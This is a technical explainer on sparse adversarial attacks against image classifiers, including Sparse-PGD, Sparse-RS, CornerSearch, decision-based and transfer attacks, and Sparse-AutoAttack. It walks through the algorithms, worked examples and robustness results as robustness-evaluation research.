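$$S_p=\{p : 0\le x+p\le 1\}, \qquad S_m=\{m\in\{0,1\}^{h\times w\times 1} : \|m\|_0\le k\}.$$

This rewriting keeps the same set of perturbations, because any perturbation that changes at most $k$ pixels equals itself multiplied by the mask of its changed pixels, and any product of an allowed magnitude and an allowed mask is a valid sparse perturbation. It also separates the limit on pixel values from the limit on the number of changed pixels. The set of allowed magnitudes, $S_p$, is convex and restricts each value on its own, as an l-infinity limit does. Only the mask involves the combinatorial choice of pixels.

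The attack never takes a gradient step on $m$ itself, since a small step cannot turn a 0 into a 1. It updates an array $\tilde m$ that holds one score per pixel, and a score can be any real number. Sparse-PGD starts $p$ and $\tilde m$ at random, computes a first mask, and then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the loss of the current perturbation and its gradient $\nabla_\delta\mathcal{L}$. Derive from it a gradient $g_p$ for the magnitudes and a gradient $g_{\tilde m}$ for the scores.
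2. Update the magnitudes: $p \leftarrow \Pi_{S_p}\big(p+\alpha\cdot\text{sign}(g_p)\big)$.
3. Update the scores: $\tilde m \leftarrow \tilde m + \beta\, g_{\tilde m}/\|g_{\tilde m}\|_2$. Skip this step if $\|g_{\tilde m}\|_2$ is below a tiny constant $\gamma$.
4. Recompute the mask: $m \leftarrow \Pi_{S_m}(\sigma(\tilde m))$.
5. Stop if the model misclassifies the altered image.
6. If the mask has stayed the same for $t$ iterations in a row, replace the scores with new random ones.

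The loop ends after $T$ iterations if no perturbation has succeeded by then. Because both updates use the same gradient, each iteration requires one forward pass through the model to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

### How the magnitudes and the scores move

Step 2 is the ordinary PGD step for an l-infinity limit, except that each value only has to stay within the valid range of the image. By default $\alpha$ is 0.25, so a value can go from black to white in four iterations. Sparse-PGD can drop a pixel with a large change as soon as its score is no longer among the highest, whereas PGD0 decides which pixels to keep by the size of their changes.

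In step 4, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The projection $\Pi_{S_m}$ sets the $k$ largest of these values to 1 and the rest to 0. The sigmoid is increasing, so it doesn't change which pixels the projection selects. It affects the attack only through the gradient calculation. The mask always contains exactly $k$ ones, although $S_m$ allows fewer. This doesn't restrict the attack, because a selected pixel can still have a magnitude of zero.

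Step 3 divides the gradient by its Euclidean length, so every step has the same length $\beta$. The default is $\beta = 0.25\sqrt{hw}$, which is 8 for a 32 by 32 pixel CIFAR-10 image and 56 for a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. Because of the square root, if all the scores in an image moved equally, each would move by 0.25 whatever the image size.

### Differentiating through the choice of pixels

To update the scores, the attack needs to know how the loss depends on them. The chain rule gives

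$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\tilde m}=\nabla_\delta\mathcal{L}\;\odot\; p\;\odot\;\frac{\partial\,\Pi_{S_m}(\sigma(\tilde m))}{\partial\tilde m}.$$

The exact value of the last factor is useless. A slight change in the scores normally leaves the $k$ largest where they were, so the mask does not change and the derivative is zero. At the point where two scores swap places, the mask jumps and the derivative does not exist. Zhong and Liu therefore ignore the projection when they differentiate and replace the last factor with $\sigma'(\tilde m)$, the slope of the sigmoid. For pixel $i$, summing over its colour channels $j$, this gives

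$$g_{\tilde m,i}=\sigma'(\tilde m_i)\sum_{j=1}^{c}\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\delta_{ij}}\,p_{ij}.$$

The sum estimates how much the loss would rise if the attack switched on a pixel outside the mask with its stored magnitude, or fall if it switched off a pixel inside the mask. The attack can therefore compare selected and unselected pixels directly. Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack ranks pixels by the same kind of product but only removes them, whereas Sparse-PGD adds up the estimates over many iterations and can bring a pixel back.

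This estimate still has two errors. It measures the effect of switching a pixel on slightly, but the pixel actually jumps from its original colour to its full new one, and gradients predict such jumps poorly. It also scores each pixel separately, although the fixed budget means that one pixel can enter only when another leaves. The gradient $\nabla_\delta\mathcal{L}$ itself is exact, because the attack computes it at the perturbation with the binary mask, whereas SAIF uses a fractional mask.

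The factor $\sigma'(\tilde m_i)$ makes extreme scores change slowly. It equals 0.25 for a score of 0, about 0.10 for a score of 2 or −2, and about 0.0003 for a score of 8 or −8. A very high score therefore falls slowly even if the pixel's contribution has turned negative, and a very low score rises slowly.

If nearly all the scores become extreme, the whole gradient shrinks towards zero. Dividing it by its length would then turn a negligible gradient into a full step of length $\beta$ and make the scores even more extreme. To prevent this, the attack leaves the scores unchanged whenever $\|g_{\tilde m}\|_2$ is below $\gamma = 2\times10^{-8}$. Zhong and Liu interpret such a small gradient as a sign that the scores lie on the flat part of the sigmoid, but it can also occur because the loss itself is flat, for example when the model gives almost all the probability to the correct class. In either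 case the mask stays the same, and after three such iterations the attack draws new scores.

### One step with four pixels

Suppose a grey-scale image has four black pixels and the attacker may change two of them. All four stored magnitudes are 0.5. The mask step $\beta$ is also 0.5, which is much smaller than the default but keeps the numbers readable. The table shows the scores through one iteration.

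| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Mask | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss gradient | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Slope of the sigmoid | 0.235 | 0.248 | 0.249 | 0.244 |
| Score gradient | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.112 | 0.024 |
| Score gradient divided by its length | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| New score | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.58 | −0.19 |
| New mask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

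The score gradient in the fifth row is the loss gradient times 0.5 times the slope, and its length is 0.116. All four scores rise because brightening any of the pixels would raise the loss. Pixel 3's score rises most and passes those of pixels 1 and 2, so the mask changes from pixels 1 and 2 to pixels 1 and 3.

The same exchange would happen later with a smaller step. With $\beta = 0.05$, pixel 3 gains about 0.04 on pixel 2 in each iteration. If the loss gradient stays the same, the mask does not change in the first two iterations, and pixel 3 replaces pixel 2 in the third.

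The attack replaces the scores with new random ones after three iterations with an unchanged mask, so scores that rise too slowly lose their gains before they can change the mask. With $\beta = 0.03$, pixel 3 would need at least four iterations to overtake pixel 2, but the attack would erase its progress after the third. The mask step size and the number of iterations allowed with an unchanged mask therefore have to be chosen together.

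### The sparse and the unprojected gradient

Step 2 needs a gradient for the magnitudes, and Sparse-PGD has two versions of it:

$$g_p=\nabla_\delta\mathcal{L}\odot m \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde g_p=\nabla_\delta\mathcal{L}\odot\sigma(\tilde m).$$

The first, the sparse gradient, follows the chain rule exactly, so magnitudes outside the mask have zero gradient. With $k=20$ on CIFAR-10, each iteration updates at most 60 of the 3,072 magnitudes. Zhong and Liu compare this to coordinate descent, which adjusts a few variables at a time, and argue that leaving most magnitudes unchanged can lead to a poor result.

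The second, the unprojected gradient, again ignores the projection, so every pixel receives an update. The idea comes from research on pruning, which removes weights from a neural network. Some pruning methods score each weight's importance and update the scores using the whole network, because using only the pruned network would update too few scores.

Step 2 uses only the sign of the gradient, so the sigmoid in $\tilde g_p$ does not give high-scoring pixels larger updates. Because the sigmoid is always positive, $\tilde g_p$ has the same sign as $\nabla_\delta\mathcal{L}$ everywhere. The sparse and unprojected versions therefore update the selected pixels identically and differ only outside the mask, where the sparse version leaves the stored magnitudes unchanged and the unprojected version moves each one by $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient.

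In the four-pixel example with $\alpha = 0.25$, the sparse gradient changes the magnitudes to (0.75, 0.75, 0.5, 0.5), and the unprojected gradient changes all four to 0.75. The new mask selects pixels 1 and 3 in both cases, so the next perturbation is (0.75, 0, 0.5, 0) with the sparse gradient and (0.75, 0, 0.75, 0) with the unprojected one. Based on the gradient alone, the loss would rise by about 0.43 with the sparse gradient and 0.65 with the unprojected one, though the real change may differ.

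The unprojected gradient matters more when a stored magnitude has the wrong sign. Suppose pixel 3 starts at mid-grey (0.5) and has a stored magnitude of −0.5, which would turn it black. Its loss gradient is 0.9, so the attack should brighten it instead, and its estimated contribution is negative. Its score falls from 0.1 to −0.38, and the mask stays on pixels 1 and 2 even though pixel 3 is the most sensitive. The sparse gradient cannot correct the magnitude while the pixel is outside the mask. The unprojected gradient raises it to −0.25, then 0, then 0.25, after which pixel 3's score starts to rise.

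Zhong and Liu describe the choice as a trade-off between exploitation (improving the current perturbation) and exploration (searching among alternatives). They consider the sparse gradient better at exploitation, because it matches what the model receives, and the unprojected gradient better at exploration.

Exploring this way has drawbacks. For an unselected pixel, the gradient describes the effect of a small change from the original colour, but the unprojected version follows that direction until the stored value reaches black or white. That may not be the best colour once the pixel is selected along with others. The unprojected version also overwrites the value a pixel had reached when it was last in the mask, whereas the sparse version keeps that value and can reuse it.

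The table below gives the robust accuracy Zhong and colleagues measured for each version on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 20 pixels and 10,000 iterations.

| Training of the attacked models | Sparse gradient | Unprojected gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (1 model) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against l-infinity (4 models) | 9.0–9.9% | 14.6–15.8% |
| Against l2 (4 models) | 6.3–15.8% | 5.8–19.2% |
| Against l1 (2 models) | 17.9–18.1% | 18.6–18.8% |
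| On PGD0's examples (2 models) | 9.9–27.3% | 21.6–37.9% |
| On Sparse-PGD's examples (2 models) | 75.9–84.6% | 75.3–81.7% |

The sparse version was stronger on nine of the fifteen models and the unprojected version on five. The unprojected version never led by more than 2.9 percentage points, while the sparse version led by 5 to 7 points on the l-infinity models and by more than 10 on the two models trained with PGD0. When the attacks could change only 10 pixels, the ordinary model still classified 7.7% of the images correctly against the unprojected version and 0.5% against the sparse version.

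Zhong and colleagues call the two versions complementary, and each does better on some models. But these averages don't measure how many images only one version breaks, which determines whether running both is worthwhile. The sparse version is probably the better choice for a tester who has time for only one. The code released with *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models* has a separate switch for each version.

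### New random scores, and when the attack stops

Even when scores accumulate, the mask can stop changing once the selected pixels have clearly higher scores than the others. Small changes to the scores then have no effect on the mask, and the attack only adjusts the colours of the same $k$ pixels. If the model still predicts the correct class after three consecutive iterations with an unchanged mask, Sparse-PGD draws new random scores.

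Reinitialising the mask changes nearly all the selected pixels, since two random sets of 20 pixels out of 1,024 share 0.4 pixels on average. Unlike an ordinary restart, it keeps the magnitudes. In the unprojected version, the newly selected pixels start from colours that have followed the gradient throughout the run. In the sparse version, most of them still have their random starting colours because the mask has not included them before.

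The rule can also make the attack abandon a good set of pixels too early. A value needs up to four steps of 0.25 to cross its whole range, but the attack moves on after three iterations without a change in the mask. In the 2024 version, the new scores determine the next perturbation, so the attack never tests the last colour update on the old pixels. The journal version reduces this problem slightly by testing that update first and changing the pixels one iteration later.

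Sparse-PGD stops as soon as it finds a perturbation that makes the model misclassify the image. It accepts every step without comparing the new loss with the old one, even if the step makes the perturbation weaker. If all iterations fail, it returns the last perturbation, which may not be the strongest it tried. This doesn't affect measured robust accuracy, which depends only on whether the attack succeeds, but it matters in adversarial training, where the model also learns from perturbations that fail to fool it.

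### What each component adds

Zhong and colleagues tested the parts of the sparse version by adding them to PGD0 one at a time. They attacked a CIFAR-10 model that had been trained against l1 perturbations using a fast method called Fast-EG-l1, again with a budget of 20 pixels. Without an attack, the model classifies 76.2% of the test images correctly.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Change from the row above |
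|---|---|---|
| PGD0 without restarts | 49.4% | |
| Separate magnitude and mask | 58.0% | +8.6 points |
| Continuous scores behind the mask | 33.9% | −24.1 points |
| New random scores when the mask is stuck | 18.1% | −15.8 points |

The split alone made the attack weaker. The projection erases small steps on a binary mask, just as it erases PGD0's small steps, so they don't accumulate. The split also introduces the problem in the example of the wrongly coloured pixel, which PGD0 avoids because it adjusts every pixel with the full gradient before it projects.

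The continuous scores brought the largest single improvement, 24.1 points over the version that only splits the perturbation. The paper gives 15.5 points in brackets because it measures each change from the PGD0 baseline.

The drop from 49.4% to 18.1% overstates Sparse-PGD's advantage, because testers usually run PGD0 with five restarts. PGD0 then left 37.1% of the images correctly classified on this model. The restarts improved its result by about 12 points, not far from the 15.8 that the random scores gained Sparse-PGD. The fairer comparison is between 37.1% and 18.1%, which still leaves Sparse-PGD well ahead.

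Each row builds on the one above, so the experiment doesn't show how much random scores would have helped without the earlier changes. It also covers only one model, on which gradient attacks work well, with no matching breakdown for the models on which random search is stronger.

The two changes that helped both concern where the attack places its pixels. Similarly, a later paper, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025), traces a failure of training with one-step sparse attacks to badly chosen pixel locations.

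### Settings, and how much they matter

For evaluation, Zhong and Liu run each version for 10,000 iterations with a constant step size and the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Attacks under other norms often do better with momentum, adaptive step sizes, or a loss built from differences between the class scores, but Zhong and Liu found that none of these improved Sparse-PGD. They also found that, for the same total number of backward passes, one long untargeted run was stronger than targeted runs, which are aimed at particular wrong classes.

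Zhong and colleagues also varied the two step sizes and the patience $t$ one at a time, using the same l1-trained model and the sparse gradient.

| Setting | Default | Values tried | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude step $\alpha$ | 0.25 | 1/16 to 1 | 18.1–19.6% |
| Mask step $\beta$ on CIFAR-10 | 8 | 2 to 32 | 18.1–21.0% |
| Iterations with an unchanged mask, $t$ | 3 | 1 to 10 | 18.1–18.5% |

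The default value gave the lowest figure in every row, tied with $t=1$ in the last. The mask step mattered most, but even setting it to four times the default or a quarter of it raised the figure by at most 2.9 points, compared with the 40 points between the best and worst versions in the component test. The results for $t$ varied by 0.4 points, or 40 of the 10,000 test images, which may be little more than chance because the attack uses random starts.

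Two of these results are also relevant to sparse attacks in general. With $\alpha = 1$, a single step moves any value to 0 or 1, so the attack gives up almost all intermediate colours. Robust accuracy was then 19.0%, less than a point worse than with the default, so intermediate shades seem to matter little, at least on this model. With $t=1$, the attack draws new scores whenever a single iteration leaves the mask unchanged, so it never keeps exactly the same pixels for more than an iteration or two. It was as strong as with the default, which suggests that it does not need to refine one set of pixels for long.

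These tests used long runs on one model, and the attack does not tolerate different settings as well in every use. In adversarial training, Sparse-PGD has only 20 iterations per batch, and frequently randomizing the scores uses up too many of them. Zhong and Liu therefore raise $t$ to 10, so that the attack spends more of its short run improving the pixels it has already chosen.

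## Attacks that use only the model's outputs

Sparse-PGD relies on gradients, which poorly predict the effect of changing a pixel completely. Random search needs no gradients. It proposes a random change, runs the model on the result and keeps the change only if the loss improves. Each run of the model, called a query, returns the scores of all classes. The method dates back at least to Rastrigin's work in 1963, and Croce and colleagues built Sparse-RS on it.

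### How Sparse-RS works

At every moment Sparse-RS holds a set $M$ of $k$ pixels and one colour for each of them. For an altered image $z$ with correct class $y$, it tries to minimise the margin loss

$$L(z) = f_y(z) - \max_{r\neq y} f_r(z).$$

The loss is negative exactly when some wrong class scores higher than the correct one. An untargeted attack proceeds as follows:

1. Choose $k$ pixels at random and give each a random corner of the colour cube, which means that every channel becomes 0 or 1. Query the model to get the starting loss.
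2. Remove a few randomly chosen pixels from $M$ and add the same number from outside it.
3. Give the new pixels random corner colours. The pixels that remain in $M$ keep theirs.
4. Query the model on the new image. Keep the change if the loss is lower than the best so far, and otherwise undo it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss is negative or the query limit $N$ is reached.

Targeted attacks minimise the cross-entropy loss of the chosen wrong class instead. To count features rather than pixels, the attack treats each colour channel as a separate grey pixel.

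The number of pixels swapped in step 2 is $\alpha^{(i)}k$ at iteration $i$, rounded to a whole number and never less than one. The share $\alpha^{(i)}$ shrinks in fixed stages, much as a gradient method reduces its step size. For $N = 10{,}000$ and the ImageNet setting $\alpha_{\text{init}} = 0.3$, the stages are:

| From iteration | 0 | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
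| $\alpha_{\text{init}}$ divided by | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
| Share of pixels swapped | 15% | 7.5% | 6% | 5% | 3.75% | 3% | 2.5% | 2% | 1.5% |

With $k = 50$, the attack first swaps seven or eight pixels at a time, then one at a time from iteration 4,000. The length of each stage is proportional to the query limit.

Croce and colleagues also tried a constant share. Small constant shares still broke most images but needed more queries on a typical image, and large shares broke fewer images. The starting value matters less, since values from 0.1 to 0.4 worked about equally well on ImageNet. Zhong and Liu later tuned the attack for their own tests, using $\alpha_{\text{init}} = 0.8$ and the cross-entropy loss. With a budget of 20 pixels, their version starts by swapping eight pixels instead of three. They report that it is stronger than the original, and they use it for all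 their Sparse-RS results.

### One swap on a small image

In a small example, a grey-scale image has six pixels, all mid-grey (0.5), and the attacker may change two of them. The model classifies the original correctly with a margin of 1, and the effects of single pixels add up. Making pixel 1 white lowers the margin by 0.3, making pixel 4 black lowers it by 0.2, and making pixel 6 black lowers it by 0.5. Pixel 3 has the largest effect, since black lowers the margin by 0.8 and white raises it by 0.8. The attacker sees only the margin after each query.

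| Query | Changed pixels | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 white, 4 black | 0.5 | Starting point |
| 2 | 1 white, 3 white | 1.5 | Undo |
| 3 | 4 black, 6 black | 0.3 | Keep |
| 4 | 3 black, 6 black | −0.3 | Keep, and stop |

The third query swaps pixel 1 for pixel 6, which moves the attack directly from one allowed pair of pixels to another. Swapping equal numbers of pixels always satisfies the discrete limit, so random search doesn't need the kind of projection that traps PGD0. It also measures the loss of each candidate with its pixels fully changed, so it doesn't depend on a prediction from the gradient.

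Some inputs are discrete. Croce and colleagues attacked an Android malware detector that takes 545,333 features, each either present or absent. The attacker could only add features, and only from the groups that leave the app working, which left up to 233,727 to choose from. Sparse-RS handled these rules without a relaxation by setting every added feature to 1 and searching only over the set $M$.

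### What the attack gives up without gradients

In the example's second query, the attack picked the most useful pixel, pixel 3, but gave it the wrong colour. It then undid the change and kept no record that pixel 3 was important. A single gradient would have shown that darkening pixel 3 was the best move. On a colour image the attack is less likely to choose the right colour, since it gives each new pixel one of eight corner colours at random. A pixel already in the set can change colour only by leaving and coming back later, which takes at least two accepted swaps.

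Croce and colleagues calculated the expected cost for a simplified case, a linear model with $d$ on-off features and one swap per query. Suppose the attacker is satisfied with any $k$ of the $m$ most useful features and already has $i$ of them. The next swap adds another only if it drops one of the $k-i$ poor features, which has probability $(k-i)/k$, and picks one of the $m-i$ remaining good ones, which has probability $(m-i)/(d-k)$. Starting with none, the expected number of queries is therefore

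$$\mathbb{E}[t_k]=\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{(d-k)\,k}{(k-i)(m-i)}.$$

A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528 channel values. With a budget of 150 values, the formula gives about 8,400 queries for random swaps to fill the set with values from the most useful tenth. Estimating every weight separately would take around 150,000 queries. Finding the exact best 150 by random swaps would take about 37 million, whereas the gradient of a linear model identifies them at once. Random search needs few queries only when many different sets of values would work. The calculation is only approximate for neural networks, because they are close to linear only near the original image.

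Zhong and Liu's tests support this. Sparse-RS became much weaker when they allowed it fewer than 100 iterations, and it was still improving at 10,000, so a longer run would break more images. Its figures are therefore loose upper bounds on robust accuracy. Zhong and Liu also attacked two traffic-sign classifiers on 500 images with a budget of 600 pixels, and Sparse-PGD was far stronger than Sparse-RS on both. On the classifier with ordinary training, Sparse-RS left 18.0% of the images correctly classified, while each version of Sparse-PGD left 0.3%. On the classifier trained on PGD0's examples, Sparse-RS left 37.6% and both versions of Sparse-PGD left none.

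### The ImageNet test

When Croce and colleagues presented Sparse-RS, it outperformed existing gradient attacks. They attacked two normally trained ImageNet networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, on 500 validation images, changing at most 50 pixels (about 0.1%) of each image. They measured robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, so a higher figure means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Access | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
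|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | Scores, 10,000 queries | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| PGD0 | Gradients | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| CornerSearch (100 images) | Scores, 600,000 queries | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| PGD0 with estimated gradients | Scores, 10,000 queries | 61.4% | 51.8% |

The attack in the last row has no access to gradients, so it estimates them by adding small random noise to the image and comparing the scores. This takes queries, and the estimated gradient is noisier than the real one, which is already a weak guide to sparse changes.

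With a budget of 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled VGG-16 on every image it had classified correctly, using a mean of 171 queries and a median of 25. With 50 pixels, the median was 88 and the mean 737. The mean is much higher because a few images used up most of the computation. The attack failed on 2.4% of the images after using all 10,000 queries, which alone adds 240 to the mean. Over ten runs with different random seeds, the success rate on VGG-16 varied by only about 0.4 percentage points.

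The gradient attack PDPGD beat Sparse-RS in a targeted test with 150 features and 100,000 queries. It forced the chosen class on 92.8% of the images for VGG-16 and 94.2% for ResNet-50, while Sparse-RS reached 90.8% and 80.0%. With 150 whole pixels, Sparse-RS was far ahead of another gradient attack, PGD0, at 95.6% against 67.8% on ResNet-50. These comparisons predate Sparse-PGD, whose sparse-gradient version matched Sparse-RS on Zhong and Liu's ordinarily trained ImageNet-100 model. Both attacks left 0.2% of the images correctly classified, so the earlier gap reflects the weakness of PGD0 more than a limit of gradient attacks in general.

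Output-only attacks can be useful even to a tester with full access to the model. ABS and Binary ABS, two classifiers of handwritten digits, run 50 steps of gradient descent 1,000 times for each prediction, so computing gradients through them is impractical. Their developers measured robust errors of 31% and 23% using the Pointwise attack with a budget of 12 pixels. Sparse-RS raised these to 55% and 51%. The tests used only 100 images, but the increases are too large to be due to chance.

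### CornerSearch and the cost of trying every pixel

Croce and Hein's CornerSearch, which beat the early greedy methods, also uses only the model's scores. Its first stage ranks all single-pixel changes, using one query for each of the eight corner colours at every pixel. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so this stage takes 401,408 queries. The second stage combines the most promising changes. In Croce and colleagues' test, it added 200,000 queries because the attack tried 200 combinations for each of the 1,000 classes.

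On CIFAR-10 the first stage of CornerSearch takes only 8,192 queries, but the attack is still slow. In Zhong and Liu's timing on 1,000 test images, it took 604 minutes and Sparse-RS took 59. CornerSearch was also weaker on the four models trained against l-infinity perturbations. With a budget of 20 pixels, it left 26.7% to 33.1% of a 1,000-image sample correctly classified, while Sparse-RS left 6.1% to 8.5% of the full test set. CornerSearch looks for the smallest number of pixels that fools the model, so it is poorly suited to a fixed budget. Ranking pixels one at a time also misses pixels that help only in combination, which Sparse-RS can find because it always tests $k$ pixels together.

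### Later attacks that read the scores

Several later attacks replace the random proposals of Sparse-RS with guided ones. BruSLeAttack (Vo and co-authors, 2024) takes its replacement pixels from a synthetic image and chooses among them by Bayesian search, according to Song and Jung (2026) in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*. Bayesian search uses the result of each query to update its estimate of which choices are promising, whereas Sparse-RS discards the information from rejected swaps.

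An attacker can also guide the search with information from a different model. *GreedyPixel* (2025) ranks the pixels using a surrogate, a model that the attacker can inspect. It then goes through them one at a time, querying the target model and keeping only changes that lower the loss. It is guaranteed to end at a point where no change to a single pixel would help. This may not be the best set of pixels, since two changes might still help together. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the search by changing small rectangles instead of freely chosen pixels. It adds and refines rectangles that cover a nominal 1% to 2% of the image. On a 224 by 224 photograph this would be 500 to 1,000 pixels, at least ten times the budget in the Sparse-RS test above.

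All score-based searches decide whether to accept a change by comparing scores from different queries, and *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) uses this weakness as a defense. Suppose the defender multiplies all the scores by a new random positive factor at each query. The predicted class never changes, but the margins are no longer comparable. In the six-pixel example, a factor of 2 on the third query would turn the margin of 0.3 into 0.6, and the attack would reject a good swap. The model would still have as many adversarial examples as before. High robust accuracy under Sparse-RS can therefore be misleading, as it can under a gradient attack.

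### Attacks that see only the predicted label

A decision-based attack has access to only the predicted class, not the scores. Sparse-RS can't use the margin to guide its search in this setting, because a swap that lowers the margin from 0.5 to 0.3 leaves the label unchanged. As *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* (2019) points out, the loss then takes only two values, −1 for success and 1 for failure.

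Sparse attacks in this setting usually work backwards. They start from an image that the model already misclassifies, which may differ from the original everywhere, and restore as many values as possible to their originals while the label stays wrong. If $z_0$ is the starting image, the attack keeps the change to value $i$ where $r_i = 1$ and undoes it where $r_i = 0$:

$$z_i = x_i + r_i\,(z_{0,i} - x_i).$$

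The aim is to minimise the number of ones in $r$ within the query limit. The Pointwise attack greedily tests which pixels it can restore, while SparseEvo evolves a population of binary masks. Neither searches for better colours, so the pixels that are not restored keep their values from the starting image.

*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) varies how many changed values the attack restores in one query. Early on, most changes are unnecessary, so the attack can restore large groups at once. Later, a large group nearly always contains a change that the attack still needs, so restoring it flips the label back and wastes the query. RLGPA therefore sets the group size to 0.1%, 0.2% or 0.4% of the values still changed, which is 150 to 600 values out of 150,000 and one to four out of 1,000.

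RLGPA also chooses among three ways to order the groups: smallest changes first, largest average change first, or groups whose values have most often been restored successfully. A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning during the attack, picks one of seven combinations of order and size. Its inputs describe the progress of the search, such as the remaining budget and the recent success rate, but do not include the image.

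In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 that changed at most 1% of the values (about 30 channel values or ten whole pixels), RLGPA succeeded on 61% of the images, SparseEvo on 25% and Pointwise on none. On ImageNet, with at most 0.5% of the values changed (about 250 whole pixels), RLGPA reached 75.5% on a ResNet-50 and 73.0% on a vision transformer, against comparison figures of 29.0% and 15.5%. Sparse-RS had forced a target class on 95.6% of the images for a ResNet-50 with 150 pixels. The two tests differ in images and query limits, but Sparse-RS's higher success rate with fewer pixels is expected, since it uses the model's scores, which carry much more information than labels.

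The neural network carries what it has learned from one image to the next. When it was tested on a fixed set of images with learning switched off, the median number of changed values was 165 before training and 23 after training on 40 images. This makes the attack stronger but complicates its use as a measure of robustness, because the result for an image can depend on how many came before it.

### Perturbations made on one model and used on another

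An attacker who cannot query the target can still craft a perturbation on a different model and hope that it works on the target, which is called a transfer attack. Zhong and Liu tested this on CIFAR-10 with two ordinarily trained networks, a VGG-11 and a ResNet-18, and a budget of 20 pixels. They set both step sizes of Sparse-PGD to 0.75 for this test. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on the target.

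| Made on → used on | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD, sparse gradient | Sparse-PGD, unprojected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 → VGG-11 | 53.9% | 58.0% | 64.9% |
| VGG-11 → ResNet-18 | 28.4% | 43.9% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-18 → ResNet-18 | 33.0% | 50.8% | 52.7% |
| ResNet-18 → VGG-11 | 37.4% | 48.0% | 56.7% |

The entries with the same architecture on both sides look surprisingly low. When Zhong and Liu ran all three attacks directly on an ordinary ResNet-18 with the same budget, each left 0.0% of the images correctly classified, so a direct attack should score close to 100%. The changed step sizes can't explain the difference, because Sparse-RS doesn't use them and still reached only 33.0%. Zhong and Liu write that they measured success on "another model", so these entries most likely refer to two separately trained copies of one architecture, although Zhong and Liu do not say so explicitly.

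On that reading, sparse perturbations depend heavily on the particular weights they were made for, and even retraining the same network stops about half of them. Sharing an architecture didn't always help, since perturbations made on the ResNet-18 with the unprojected gradient worked better on the VGG-11 (56.7%) than on another ResNet-18 (52.7%). This suggests that the VGG-11 is easier to fool. The figures may also be lower because, by default, both attacks stop as soon as the source model makes a mistake. The image may then lie only just past that model's decision boundary, and a slightly different model may still classify it correctly.

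Transfer was much weaker in Song and Jung's ImageNet test. They made perturbations on a ResNet-50 and measured the average success rate on five other convolutional networks and on five vision transformers, counting only images that each target normally classifies correctly. The attacks could change 10% of the pixels, but each value by at most 10/255. Both versions of Sparse-PGD fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.95% of the images. On the other convolutional networks, the sparse version averaged 14.5%, the unprojected version 20.3% and PGD0 18.8%. On the transformers, none of them exceeded 7%. Sparse-PGD's advantage as a direct attack largely disappeared in transfer. Zhong and Liu's threat model had no cap on how much a pixel could change, which probably explains part of the gap between the two studies.

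He, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack*, attribute the poor transfer to overfitting, because these attacks fit each perturbation to one image and one model's gradients. Their method, TSAA, instead trains a generator network on the whole ImageNet training set to produce a sparse perturbation for any image. One branch produces the magnitudes and another the mask. TSAA needs the source model only during training, after which the generator makes each perturbation in a single pass.

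With no cap on the size of a change, the perturbations TSAA made for an Inception-v3 fooled a ResNet-50 on 63.8% of the images and changed 0.46% of the pixels on average. GreedyFool's perturbations succeeded on 15.1% and changed 0.67% of the pixels. At a similar transfer rate, TSAA took 6 milliseconds per image, not counting the time to train its generator, and GreedyFool took 20.5 seconds.

A generator limits the number of changed pixels only on average, so it can change more of them in difficult images. Song and Jung found that over 60% of the perturbations from TSAA and from GPG, a newer generator, exceeded the 10% limit. When any perturbation over the limit counted as a failure, the average success rate over the ten target models was 6.4% for TSAA and 8.0% for GPG, compared with 12.8% for PGD0 and 13.6% for the unprojected version of Sparse-PGD. Song and Jung then adjusted the penalty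 on the number of changed pixels after every training epoch, raising it when the generator changed too many and lowering it when it changed too few. With this control, both generators again had higher success rates than the gradient attacks, even under the strict limit. When only the average density counted, TSAA's success rate on the convolutional networks rose from 25.2% to 40.8%.

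## Combining both kinds of attack in Sparse-AutoAttack

Gradient attacks and random search fail on different models, and a tester usually can't tell in advance which will fail on a new model. Sparse-AutoAttack runs two versions of Sparse-PGD and then Sparse-RS, and counts an image as broken if any of the three succeeds. Its design follows AutoAttack, a widely used test of robustness to l-infinity and l2 perturbations.

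### AutoAttack and its fixed settings

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tried to solve a recurring problem: researchers reported high robust accuracy for new defences, but stronger attacks then broke many of them. Croce and Hein blame poorly tuned attacks and reliance on one kind of attack. AutoAttack combines four attacks and fixes all their settings in advance, so the tester has nothing to tune.

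Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with a step twice the size of the perturbation limit and checks its progress at fixed points in the run. It halves the step size and returns to the best perturbation so far if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.

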